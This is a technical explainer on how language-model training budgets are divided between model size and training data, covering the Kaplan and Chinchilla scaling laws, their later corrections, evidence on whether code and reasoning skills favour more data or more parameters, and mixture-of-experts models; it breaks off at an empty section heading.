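# Larger Models or More Training Data: What Improves Reasoning in Language Models

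## How a training budget is divided between model size and data

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Given the start of a passage, it assigns a probability to every candidate for the next fragment. Training runs the network over an enormous quantity of text and adjusts its internal numbers to give higher probabilities to the fragments that came next. The long first stage, on general text, is called pretraining. After pretraining, the network can also answer questions, write programs and work through mathematics problems, with varying success. A developer who wants better results can spend money on a larger network, on training with more text, or on using a stronger model to write text that teaches more per page.

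These options draw on the same budget, and researchers still disagree about which improves reasoning most. They have the best measurements for the trade-off between model size and the amount of training text at a fixed amount of computation. Those measurements track how well a model predicts text, which is related to reasoning but not the same thing.

### Parameters, tokens, loss and compute

A network's parameters are its adjustable numbers. Model size, N, is the number of parameters, so a 70B model has 70 billion. Text is split into tokens, which are common words or pieces of rarer ones. D is the number of tokens a model trains on, including repeats.

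Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it was not trained on. It is the average, over every token in the text, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 1.97 corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 14% (as a geometric mean).

Loss per token depends on how the tokenizer splits the text. A model with longer tokens makes fewer predictions, but each one is harder. Researchers therefore often convert the loss to bits per byte, which can be compared across models with different tokenizers. The conversion expresses the loss in base-2 logarithms and divides it by the average number of bytes per token. If tokens average four bytes, a loss of 1.97 is 2.84 bits per token, or 0.71 bits per byte.

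Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) that training takes. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gave the count that most later work uses. For a model with N parameters, processing one token takes a multiplication and an addition per parameter, or 2N operations. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, or 4N. The total is about 6N operations per token, so training on D tokens takes C ≈ 6ND. The formula holds for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. It omits some of the operations that relate tokens to one another, but these are a small share of the total unless passages are very long compared with the width of the network. Doubling either N or D doubles the training compute.

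### What counts as reasoning, and as synthetic data

In this literature, "reasoning" in practice means whatever a few benchmarks test. GSM8K contains grade-school arithmetic word problems. HumanEval and MBPP require short Python programs, which the tester then runs. Other benchmarks include formal logic, or school and university mathematics. All these tasks take several dependent steps, and models usually do better when they write out those steps, called a reasoning trace, before answering. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) describes this method, known as chain-of-thought reasoning, and notes that developers can produce it by training the model or by asking it to think step by step.

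A result about programming may not hold for word problems, so it matters which benchmark a claim is based on. Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) say in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* that they use code as a proxy for reasoning because they found reasoning itself too hard to define.

Synthetic data is training text that a language model wrote. One kind is rewritten documents, where a model rephrases or reorganises ordinary web pages for use in pretraining. Another is worked solutions, where a stronger model (the teacher) solves problems and a second model (the student) trains on the teacher's traces. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) compares training Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on traces from DeepSeek-R1 with training it on traces from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. A third kind is model-generated feedback, where the teacher grades the student's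 own attempts or supplies its token probabilities for the student to match, without writing text for it to copy. Each kind enters training at a different point, and there is no reason to expect them all to trade off against model size in the same way.

### The loss law and its optimum

The standard description of how loss depends on size and data comes from DeepMind, where Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted this formula to the final losses of more than 400 training runs:

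L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, since the next word rarely follows with certainty from the words before it. A/N^a is the extra loss from having a finite number of parameters, and it shrinks as the model grows. B/D^b is the extra loss from training on a finite amount of text. Theory doesn't give values for A, B, a, b and E, so researchers estimate them from training runs, and the estimates are specific to the dataset, tokenizer and training recipe used. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the formula assumes every token is new to the model, which stops being true when unique data runs short.

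The exponents a and b are both estimated at about one third, so progress is slow. At the best current estimate of a, 0.3478, doubling the parameters removes about 21% of the size term, and halving that term takes about 7.3 times as many parameters.

Now fix the compute. If C = 6ND, choosing N also chooses D, because D = C/(6N), and the loss becomes a function of N alone:

L(N) = E + A·N^(−a) + B·(6N/C)^b

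Making N larger shrinks the middle term and swells the last one. The lowest point is where the derivative is zero:

−a·A·N^(−a−1) + b·B·(6/C)^b·N^(b−1) = 0

Multiplying through by N and putting D back in gives the condition for the optimum:

a·A/N^a = b·B/D^b

The two sides of the equation measure how much the loss falls when N or D increases. A 1% increase in N lowers the loss by about 1% of a·A/N^a, and a 1% increase in D lowers it by about 1% of b·B/D^b. The sides are equal at the compute-optimal split, so a small percentage increase in either factor helps equally. Both increases also require the same additional compute, since compute depends on the product of N and D. When the sides differ, the developer can lower the loss without using more compute by increasing one factor and reducing the other.

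Solving for N shows how the best size changes with the budget:

N = G·(C/6)^(b/(a+b)), where G = (a·A / b·B)^(1/(a+b))

The best D grows as C^(a/(a+b)). If a and b are equal, the exponents for model size and data are both one half, so a hundredfold larger budget calls for ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens. Researchers in the early 2020s disagreed about the values of these exponents.

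### How IsoFLOP curves locate the optimum

One can also find the optimum without relying on the formula, by using IsoFLOP curves. Each curve plots loss against N for models trained with the same amount of compute. Small models trained on a lot of text are at the left end, large models trained on little text are at the right, and loss is lowest in between. Hoffmann and colleagues trained such sets of models at nine budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 operations. At each budget they fitted a parabola to loss against the logarithm of N and found its lowest point. They then fitted a straight line through the nine lowest points, with both N and C on logarithmic scales, to estimate how the best model size grows with compute. They extended this line to the budget of the largest model DeepMind had then trained, which was almost 200 times the largest of the nine budgets.

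*Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta, DeepSeek, Microsoft and Amazon have all since used the method, and shows that it is biased. The valley is not exactly a parabola, so unless a equals b, the bottom of the fitted parabola is slightly to one side of the true minimum, even on artificial data without noise. The error grows when the sampled sizes are widely spread or off-centre. On points digitised from Meta's Llama 3 report, the parabola method recommended about 60% more tokens than a direct fit of the formula did. Dropping the badly centred and nearly flat curves removed most of the gap.

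By their estimate, the 60% mistake cost 6.5% of the training budget of Llama 3 405B, or about $1.4 million. The penalty is small for such a large error because loss changes little near the best split. With the corrected constants given further on, and the compute of a 70B model on 1.4 trillion tokens, a model twice the best size trained on half the tokens has a loss only about 0.005 higher. A model half the best size trained on twice the tokens has the same increase. A developer who is already within a factor of two of the best split can therefore do little to lower the loss by adjusting it.

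### From favouring size to equal growth

Kaplan and colleagues, working mostly at OpenAI, addressed this question first. From models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, they concluded that as compute C increases, the best model size N grows as C^0.73 and the best number of training tokens D only as C^0.27. They advised training very large models on a modest amount of text and stopping well before the loss levelled off. The models of the next two years fit this pattern. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, less than two per parameter. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on the same number of tokens.

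Hoffmann and colleagues reached a different answer using three methods. Training curves of fixed-size models gave exponents of 0.50 for both N and D. IsoFLOP curves gave 0.49 for N and 0.51 for D, and the fitted formula gave 0.46 and 0.54. All three results imply that size and data should grow at about the same rate, which would make Gopher about four times too large. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a 70B model, on 1.4 trillion tokens with the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0% on MMLU, an exam-style test in 57 subjects, and 65.1% against 54.4% on 62 tasks from the BIG-bench collection.

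Chinchilla did worse than Gopher on only eight of those 119 tasks, and four of the eight were college mathematics, formal logic, mathematical induction and logical arguments. This is at most weak evidence that reasoning benefits more from model size than general prediction does, because there was only one model of each kind, and the two differed in optimizer, tokenizer and data weighting as well as in size. Chinchilla also did at least as well as Gopher on the other mathematics subjects in MMLU.

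Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that their result differed from Kaplan's because of the learning-rate schedule, the plan by which training takes smaller steps as it goes on. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* by reproducing Kaplan's procedure and correcting it one piece at a time. They tried to match Kaplan's raw exponent, which was 0.88 before an adjustment for batch size brought it to 0.73, and got 0.84 on a web dataset called RefinedWeb. Counting the operations in the network's last layer, which Kaplan had left out, lowered the exponent to 0.71. Shortening the warmup, the opening phase of small steps that had taken up most of the small models' training, lowered it to 0.60. Matching the learning-rate schedule to each run lowered it only to 0.57. Finally, they dropped the decaying schedule and tuned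 batch size and optimizer settings for each model size, which gave an exponent of 0.50.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute more of Kaplan's error to how parameters were counted. Kaplan's N excluded the embedding parameters, the table that turns tokens into numbers, which make up a large share of very small models. When Pearce and Song recomputed Chinchilla's formula with Kaplan's way of counting over Kaplan's range of sizes, the apparent exponent rose to between 0.74 and 0.78. More recently, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found that the way of counting parameters matters little and that tuning matters enormously. With 16 or fewer hyperparameter settings per model size, they could not estimate a usable law, but with 256 they got an accurate one. Kaplan's errors did push the estimate towards larger models,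 but how much each error contributed remains an open question.

Hoffmann's own fit also had errors. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, noticed that its published constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla was trained on 20 and Hoffmann's other two methods supported 20. They recovered 240 data points from a figure in Hoffmann's paper and fitted the formula again. The original optimizer had stopped early because of a scaling choice, as one of Hoffmann's lead authors later confirmed, and the paper had also rounded the constants so much that they gave poor predictions. The corrected constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658. With these constants, the optimal N grows as C^0.51, with a standard error of 0.02 in the exponent, and the optimal ratio is around 20 tokens per parameter.

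The ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter has become a rule of thumb. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the original paper's parameter counts differ by as much as 15% from those implied by its model designs, but that the ratio stays near 20 whichever counts one uses. This shows only that the ratio is robust within one analysis of one set of training runs. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work at DeepSeek in which better-quality text called for fewer tokens per parameter, so the ratio is not the same for all data.

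### What a doubling buys

The corrected constants can be used to estimate the tradeoff between model size and data, for example by comparing Chinchilla, a 70B model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, with an 8B model trained on 15 trillion tokens. The 8B model is overtrained, meaning it was trained on many more tokens than the compute-optimal number.

| Run | Tokens per parameter | Size term A/N^a | Data term B/D^b | Loss saved by doubling N | Loss saved by doubling D |
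| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70B on 1.4T tokens | 20 | 0.0815 | 0.0752 | 0.0175 | 0.0168 |
| 8B on 15T tokens | 1,875 | 0.1733 | 0.0316 | 0.0371 | 0.0071 |

Doubling either the parameters or the training tokens doubles the training compute, so the two can be compared directly. For the 70B model, they reduce loss by almost the same amount, as expected near the optimum. For the 8B model, doubling the parameters reduces loss about five times as much as doubling the tokens.

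The two runs use similar amounts of compute, 5.9 × 10^23 operations for the 70B model and 7.2 × 10^23 for the 8B. The formula gives a loss of 1.974 for the 70B model and 2.022 for the 8B, so the smaller model is worse despite using more compute. A 16B model trained on 7.5 trillion tokens would use the same compute as the 8B run and have a loss about 0.028 lower. Developers knowingly overtrain small models because they are cheaper to run. Czech and colleagues say that deliberate overtraining is the usual plan for small and medium production models.

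The 8B row is less reliable than the 70B row. Hoffmann's runs went up to about 500 billion tokens, and 15 trillion is thirty times that. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) also shows that the formula is inaccurate in this region. The formula treats size and data as independent, so an extra trillion tokens lowers the loss by the same amount for a small model as for a large one. In the paper's measurements, more data lowers the loss further when the model is bigger. The additive formula is accurate in the middle of the paper's grid of runs but off by several percent at the corners, where N and D are most out of balance. An error of 2% in a loss near 2 is 0.04, as large as the savings in the table, although some of it would cancel when comparing two predictions.

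To fix this, they raise the sum of the two terms to a power k, so that L = E + (A/N^a + B/D^b)^k, which is Hoffmann's law when k = 1. On their own grid, the change cut the average error for the largest held-out runs from 5.2% to 0.7%. The condition for the optimum keeps its algebraic form, but the fitted constants change, and the tokens per parameter that the two formulas recommend increasingly differ as the budget grows, reaching a hundredfold gap at the largest budgets. At the budget in the table, the direction of the result probably holds, but the factor of five is less certain.

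### Why loss does not settle the question for reasoning

Everything so far concerns average loss over general text, very little of which involves reasoning. Roberts and colleagues describe validation loss as in effect a weighted mixture of everything the model is supposed to learn. The choice of validation text determines the weights. When they changed that text and kept compute fixed, the estimated best model size moved by more than 30% at their smallest budget and by over 10% at the three largest. If skills respond differently to model size and data, the best split for the mixture need not be the best for any one skill.

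*Capability Salience Vector* (2025) tests how well average loss forecasts reasoning scores. It compares the plain average over all tokens with a weighted loss that emphasises the tokens relevant to a given skill. For GSM8K, the mean squared error of the forecast was 0.075 with the plain average and 0.006 with the weighted loss, equivalent to typical errors of about 27 and 8 percentage points of accuracy. The plain average did slightly better for HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion. Average loss is therefore a decent guide to HellaSwag, the benchmark most like text prediction, but a poor one to GSM8K, which requires arithmetic.

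Training loss and task loss sometimes move in opposite directions. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) studies models that use only some of their parameters on each token. As training loss fell, loss on HumanEval and MBPP fell too, up to a point, and then began to rise. The paper also extended one run from 125 billion tokens to a trillion and found only marginal gains on GSM8K, which it attributes to a shortage of good mathematical text in the corpus. This eightfold increase in D is large in terms of the loss formula, but it improved GSM8K little because D counts tokens regardless of their content.

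However, *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports that benchmark results plotted against validation loss fall on a single curve for runs of all sizes, with several different ways of stretching a limited dataset. If so, validation loss alone is enough to predict benchmark results. But small models score close to chance on GSM8K and HumanEval, so the paper uses bits per byte of the reference answer for those two benchmarks. This measures how predictable the model finds a correct solution it is given, and producing one is harder. In *Capability Salience Vector*, the loss on correct answers predicted GSM8K accuracy even worse than the plain average loss did.

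Differences in what was held fixed explain part of the disagreement. Lourie and colleagues cite earlier work in which models with equal loss had equal abilities, provided they shared the same pretraining data. Loss may therefore be a fair way to compare a larger model with a longer run on the same corpus, but not to compare either with a model trained on a better corpus. There are exceptions even when the data is fixed. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) varied a single training setting and found, in three of five groups of models, cases where the model with the lower pretraining loss did worse on step-by-step reasoning tasks after fine-tuning.

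Another difficulty is that accuracy does not improve steadily as loss falls. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model must get every one right. At 80% reliability per step it solves 11% of such problems, at 90% it solves 35%, at 95% it solves 60%, and at 99% it solves 90%. As per-step reliability rises smoothly, the score stays nearly flat for a long stretch, climbs steeply and then levels off. The same 0.02 reduction in loss can therefore barely change one model's accuracy and raise another's by several points. Accuracy also fluctuates from one checkpoint to the next, especially in small models. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) finds smoother trends in bits per byte, as earlier work had. For these reasons, many experiments on reasoning report loss instead of accuracy.

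Researchers commonly predict a benchmark score from a training budget in two steps, as Meta did for Llama 3. They first use the budget to predict the loss on the benchmark's answers, then convert that loss to accuracy with an S-shaped curve. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses this method but has to fit a separate curve for every benchmark and every dataset, because the relationship between loss and accuracy changes with the data.

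Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue that errors pile up over the two steps and that one does better to skip the loss. In 130 training runs at Apple, with models of up to 17 billion parameters, they fitted accuracy Q directly:

−log Q = A/N^a + B/D^b

This is Hoffmann's formula without the floor, on the assumption that a perfect model would get everything right. It gives an S-shaped curve and works tolerably for reasoning. When they extrapolated a simpler version that depends on compute alone to budgets up to 6.7 times larger, the average miss on GSM8K was 5.6 percentage points, the largest among twelve benchmarks but still usable. (A tenth of their training text was mathematical reasoning data, which cannot have hurt.)

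The constants in this formula are specific to each benchmark. The values of a and b for GSM8K need not match those for text prediction or a trivia quiz, and the optimal split between model size and data depends on them. The 20-to-1 rule applies to average text, so researchers who want the corresponding ratio for reasoning have to measure it separately for each skill.

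## Whether reasoning needs more data than factual recall does

Roberts and colleagues measured the best way to split a fixed amount of training compute between parameters and tokens for two skills, answering factual questions and writing code. They found that code is data-hungry, meaning it does best with fewer parameters and more tokens than the split that is best for overall loss, while factual recall is capacity-hungry, meaning it does best with more parameters and fewer tokens. This is the main experimental reason for thinking that reasoning gains more from data than from size. The evidence is fairly good for code at small scale, but the inference from code to reasoning in general is much weaker.

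### A separate optimum for each skill

The experiment covered nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 operations, and models of 40 million to 8 billion parameters. The largest budget was only about a two-hundredth of Chinchilla's. About 58% of the training text came from documents rich in facts, 20% from documents containing code, and the rest from other documents.

Roberts and colleagues measured the models' loss on the reference answers in 19 datasets. The knowledge questions came from TriviaQA, Natural Questions, the MMLU subjects that mainly test knowledge, and SQuAD, a reading test whose passages they removed so that the models had to answer from memory. The code tasks ranged from writing short functions, as in HumanEval and MBPP, to completing files in large repositories. They used IsoFLOP curves to find the best model size for each dataset and compute budget.

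Roberts and colleagues formed their hypothesis on nine of the datasets and checked it on the other ten, to avoid reading a pattern into noise. In both groups, every knowledge dataset was capacity-hungry and every code dataset was data-hungry. The check is not fully independent, because the held-out knowledge questions are other portions of the same four sources, and two code datasets in the first group are versions of HumanEval and MBPP in other programming languages. The averages leave out one held-out dataset, SWE-bench. Its best model size at the two smallest budgets lay outside the range they had trained, on the data-hungry side, so including it would have strengthened the result.

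The researchers took the overall optimum, which separates data-hungry skills from capacity-hungry ones, from Meta's Llama 3 report instead of measuring it on their own models. Meta has not released the details of its validation text. Whether code falls below the optimum and knowledge above it therefore depends partly on Meta's data. The gap between code and knowledge does not depend on that data, because the researchers measured both skills on the same set of models.

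### Changing the data mix

The training text contained almost three times as much knowledge as code, which could produce a gap by itself. Suppose that only a share s of the training tokens helps with a skill and the rest does nothing. The data term in the loss formula then depends on sD instead of D, and the best model size at compute C becomes

N = G·(s·C/6)^(b/(a+b))

Raising the share of relevant text increases the best model size as much as raising compute by the same factor. If a and b are equal, quadrupling the share doubles the best size. In that case, with shares of 58% for knowledge and 20% for code, the best model for knowledge would be about 1.7 times as large as the best model for code, even if the two skills were otherwise identical.

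Roberts and colleagues tested for this at their smallest budget, 6 × 10^18 operations. They labelled the sources in the training text as knowledge, code or other, then made five new mixes with between 11% and more than 80% code, and four with between 22% and 85% knowledge. They trained 16 models of different sizes on each mix and again found the best size for each skill.

Adding code to the training mix lowered the loss on code more than moving up to the next compute budget did with the original mix. It also raised the best model size for code, as the formula predicts. The results for knowledge showed the same trend but were noisier, perhaps because facts are scattered across many kinds of documents and are hard to label.

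They then compared the best model size for each skill when both had equal shares of the training mix, for example code in a mix with 40% code and knowledge in a mix with 40% knowledge. Knowledge still needed more parameters, and its best size rose faster as its share grew. So the composition of the training text accounts for some of the original gap, but apparently not all of it.

Better labels would make this conclusion easier to trust. If many documents labelled "other" contain useful facts, a mix labelled 40% knowledge contains more than 40%, and the formula would predict a larger best size for that reason alone. The comparison also covers only one budget, because repeating it at the other eight would have required well over a thousand more models.

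Some changes to the training data leave the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters about the same. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* compares several ways of filtering web text, including one that picks documents resembling benchmark questions. The ratio stayed at about 10 to 12 tokens per parameter with every filter. Changing how web pages are filtered is probably a milder change than quadrupling the share of code.

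### Why facts might take more parameters

Roberts and colleagues suggest that code is easier to compress than knowledge. Programs reuse the same syntax and idioms, so a model that has learned these patterns can predict a lot of code it has never seen. A person's date of birth can't be predicted from a pattern, so the model has to store it. If they are right, the number of parameters needed for recall grows with the number of facts in the training text, while the number needed for code grows more slowly.

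The experiment did not test this hypothesis directly, but one observation fits it. The gap between code and knowledge was wider when Roberts and colleagues counted only Python benchmarks, and benchmarks with many programming languages benefited more from larger models. Small models may see too little of the rarer languages to learn their patterns. The researchers had not designed their two groups of datasets to check this, and they leave it to later work.

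There is independent support for the finding on code. Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, trained 117 models of 0.2 to 3.8 billion parameters on code alone and measured their loss on a company's private codebase. They then compared three splits of a larger budget, about 5.4 × 10^21 operations:

| Model size | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Loss on code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
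| 6.37B | 127B | 20 | 0.2568 |
| 2.27B | 341B | 150 | 0.2538 |
| 1.34B | 567B | 424 | 0.2585 |

The middle run, at more than seven times the usual 20 tokens per parameter, did best. It beat the 20-to-1 run by only 1.2%, and there was only one run at each ratio, but the optimum predicted from the 117 smaller runs was close to 150 tokens per parameter.

Luo and colleagues' fit of Hoffmann's formula to code gives a = 0.485 and b = 0.298, so the size term shrinks faster as the model grows than the data term does as tokens accumulate. For the 6.37B model, the fitted size term is 0.009 and the data term is 0.037, so most of the reducible loss comes from the shortage of data. A skill can therefore be data-hungry because each extra token improves the model only a little. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the repetitiveness of code, since a model must process a lot of it to encounter anything new.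 They also found that enlarging the model helped code more than it helped ordinary language, so size still matters for a data-hungry skill.

With these exponents, the best model size for code grows as C^0.38 and the best number of tokens as C^0.62. The best ratio of tokens to parameters therefore rises with the budget, and the formula gives a ratio of about 40 at Roberts's smallest budget. The smaller exponent for model size would also explain why the best size rose more slowly for code than for knowledge as the relevant share grew. These inferences are rough, because the formula overestimated the loss of the three large runs by between 1.7% and 3.5%, while the losses of those runs differed by at most 1.9%.

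### Choosing a validation set

Roberts and colleagues compared three public sources of validation text to see how much the choice matters: FineWeb (general web text), FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) and The Stack (code). As they raised the ratio of code to knowledge in the training mix, loss rose steadily on both web sets and fell steadily on The Stack, so none of the three behaved like a blend of code and knowledge skills.

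The best model size was also larger when measured on the web sets than on The Stack, which explains the shifts of more than 30% and 10% mentioned earlier. With some of the altered mixes, the difference at the smallest budget was almost 50%. At fixed compute, a model 30% larger trains on 23% fewer tokens, so a developer who validates a coding model on web pages will tend to make it too large and train it on too few tokens.

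One model size can suit both skills at a particular data mix. At the smallest budget, that mix had about 2.1 times as much code as knowledge for the first group of datasets and 2.7 times as much for the held-out group. But loss on each web set and on The Stack keeps improving as the mix moves towards one extreme, so these datasets give no reason to prefer that mix. A team that fixes the model size before experimenting with the data mix may end up with the wrong size for the mix it chooses.

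Choosing the wrong model size seems to do little harm. On general text, the corrected Chinchilla constants imply that a 30% error in model size raises the loss by about 0.005 at Roberts's smallest budget, and that a 10% error at the largest raises it by about 0.0002. Luo's 6.37B model was 2.8 times the size of the best of the three and did only 1.2% worse. The choice of validation set therefore matters a good deal when estimating a skill's optimum but has little effect on the resulting model's quality. Roberts and colleagues speculate that accuracy could be more sensitive than loss, but they did not measure this.

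### From code to reasoning

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Scaling in Large Language Model Reasoning*, use "reasoning" only for tasks that require a nontrivial transformation of information, not for retrieval or fluent writing. Code benchmarks fit this definition when the model has to devise an algorithm. Loss on a reference program is a less suitable measure because it averages over every token, including brackets, keywords and variable names that the model can predict from common patterns. Some of code's need for data may therefore come from its syntax. Roberts and colleagues' models also answered without writing out any working, and the researchers acknowledge that other kinds of reasoning may differ from code.

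Evidence from mathematics is mostly indirect. Mixture-of-experts models show a similar contrast between recall and reasoning. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) found that the best share of rewritten text rises faster with compute for mathematics and code than for question answering. Neither result gives the best split between parameters and tokens for mathematics.

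Controlled experiments have tested logical reasoning with artificial data. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2 models on invented facts, such as who is whose instructor, and on questions that chain those facts together, such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" The models had to answer without writing the intermediate names. About 20,000 training questions were enough for chains of two facts. Chains of three took ten times as many, and chains of four took a hundred times as many. With half as many questions as they needed, accuracy on the three- and four-fact chains was still below 7%.

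Longer chains needed more training questions because they allow more combinations of relations. With 20 relations to choose from at each step, every additional step multiplies the number of possible questions by 20. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation at each of the first two steps, four-step chains needed no more training questions than two-step chains had.

This is good evidence that reasoning without written steps needs many varied examples, but weaker evidence about the trade-off with model size. For each chain length, the model and the number of training steps stayed the same, so a larger set of questions meant fewer repeats and no additional training compute. Longer chains also require more layers, according to both the experiments and a theoretical lower bound, so they need more capacity too. A model that writes down each intermediate name only has to look up one fact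 at a time, which may remove much of the difficulty.

Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*, held the data fixed and varied the model size. They trained models on a network of facts, and the models had to infer missing facts using hidden rules, such as that a father's father is a grandfather. Beyond a certain size, larger models did no better, and with prolonged training they overfitted and did worse. That size grew with the complexity of the network, by about 124 parameters per bit of complexity, or 0.008 bits per parameter.

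Earlier work estimated that language models can memorise about 2 bits of facts per parameter. That figure measures the information in the facts themselves, whereas Wang and colleagues' figure for reasoning measures the uncertainty of a random walk through the network, and they warn that the two measures differ fundamentally. A direct comparison would imply that reasoning needs about 250 times as many parameters as recall, the reverse of what Roberts and colleagues found. Wang and colleagues' experiment does suggest that extra parameters stop helping once there are no more rules to learn from the data.

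### Contrary evidence from released models

The clearest disagreement comes from *Sloth* (Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues, 2024), which analysed the scores of 30 published model families on 12 benchmarks without training any models. The paper assumes that a few underlying skills explain the scores, and that each skill depends on the logarithm of model size, the logarithm of training tokens, the product of the two logarithms, and a constant for each family. The skill labelled reasoning, which draws on tasks such as GSM8K, harder mathematics and logic puzzles, was "primarily a function of model size" and depended little on tokens. The skill labelled knowledge depended strongly on both size and tokens.

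Their formula gives these best splits:

| Training compute | Reasoning | Knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 × 10^21 | 0.93B on 0.18T tokens | 0.16B on 1.04T tokens |
| 5.8 × 10^21 | 5.36B on 0.18T tokens | 0.16B on 6.02T tokens |
| 3.3 × 10^22 | 30.98B on 0.18T tokens | 0.37B on 15T tokens |
| 1.9 × 10^23 | 72B on 0.45T tokens | 2.15B on 15T tokens |

At every budget, the formula recommends a larger model for reasoning and more data for knowledge. But the exact numbers mean little, because Maia Polo and colleagues restricted the answers to the range of model sizes and token counts in their data, and every row of the table is at one of those limits. For reasoning, the formula in effect recommends the largest model allowed.

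The labels in *Sloth* also differ from those of Roberts and colleagues. Its "knowledge" category covers school science questions, sentence completion and common-sense puzzles, but no trivia. *Sloth* counts MMLU mainly towards reasoning, whereas Roberts and colleagues used most of its subjects to measure knowledge. If recall depends more on model size than on data, including MMLU in a reasoning score will make reasoning look somewhat more dependent on size too.

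Developers often train all the sizes in a model family on the same number of tokens, so the effect of token count is hard to separate from other differences between families, such as the quality of the text. Roberts and colleagues avoided this problem by training every model themselves with compute held fixed.

Still, *Sloth* has the advantages of including models of up to about 70 billion parameters and scoring mathematics by whether the model solved the problem. It also found that the reasoning skill was by far the best predictor of HumanEval scores, which supports using code as a proxy but makes the conflict over model size harder to dismiss. The two results may both hold if predicting a reference program depends mostly on having trained on enough code, while solving a problem from start to finish depends more on size. Testing that would take fixed-compute runs scored on solutions the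 models write themselves, with models large enough to solve a fair number of the problems.

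## How much model capacity reasoning requires

A larger dense model can store more, because it has more parameters, and it does more computation on every token, because it uses all of those parameters each time. If larger models reason better, either change could be the cause. Mixture-of-experts models let researchers vary storage and computation separately. Experiments with these models suggest that factual recall depends mostly on storage, while reasoning depends more on computation per token.

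### How mixture-of-experts models separate storage from computation

Most language models are stacks of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token on its own. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model replaces the single feed-forward block with many parallel blocks called experts. A small component called the router scores every expert for the current token. The layer runs only the k highest-scoring experts and adds their outputs, weighted by those scores.

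A mixture-of-experts model needs enough memory to store all its parameters, but its computation per token depends on its active parameters, the ones it uses for that token. Training compute is therefore about 6 × active parameters × training tokens. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of Kimi K2, an open Chinese model with 1.04 trillion total parameters and 32.6 billion active ones. Its router picks 8 of 384 experts for each token. Kimi K2 needs about as much computation per token as a dense 33B model, but about a terabyte of memory even at one byte per parameter.

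*Slicing and Dicing* (2026) points out that adding experts while keeping k fixed adds almost no computation. Each new expert still takes up memory, however. A model is sparser when it uses a smaller fraction of its experts on each token.

### Extra experts help recall more than reasoning

*Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues, 2024) argued that extra experts help a model memorise but cannot make up for a lack of width. Width is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token as it passes from layer to layer.

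The proof covers a one-layer model and a simple reasoning problem, which is to decide from a list of the links in a network whether a two-step path joins two particular points. The attention step has to pack the relevant links into one vector before the router chooses an expert. If the vector is too narrow to hold them, adding experts cannot recover the missing links. The necessary width grows almost in proportion to the number of points, V. A dense model of width V can solve the problem. An MoE model with K experts and the same total parameters has a width of only V/√K, because the size of each block grows with the square of the width. Once K exceeds roughly the square of the logarithm of the input length, the MoE model is too narrow to solve the problem.

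To memorise n arbitrary yes-or-no labels, a dense model needs on the order of n parameters, and it uses all of them on every token. A mixture-of-experts model also needs about n parameters in total, but its router can send a share of the examples to each expert. With the best number of experts, it uses only about √(nm) parameters per token, where m is the width. For a million labels and a width of 100, that is about 10,000 active parameters instead of a million, ignoring constants and logarithms.

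These theorems cover a single layer, and a deeper model might avoid the limit by working in stages. Jelassi and colleagues therefore trained 12-layer models on two artificial tasks. In the first, models memorised phone books of up to three million entries. The largest phone book a model could learn depended on its total parameters, and an MoE model with 42 million active parameters beat a dense model with ten times as many. In the second, models had to find the shortest path through networks of 50 points that they had not seen. Adding experts helped little on this task, and accuracy depended on the number of active parameters.

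The pattern was similar in 20-layer models pretrained on about 63 billion tokens of general text or mathematics. MoE models scored about the same as dense models with equal total parameters on factual questions, but lower on mathematics benchmarks, including GSM8K.

Comparing models with equal total parameters holds memory fixed and lets computation vary. The dense model does far more computation per token, so its advantage in mathematics is expected, but surprisingly the extra computation did not improve recall. For a developer with limited compute, comparing models with equal active parameters is more useful. In that comparison, adding experts kept improving recall, while the gains in reasoning levelled off.

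### When extra experts make reasoning worse

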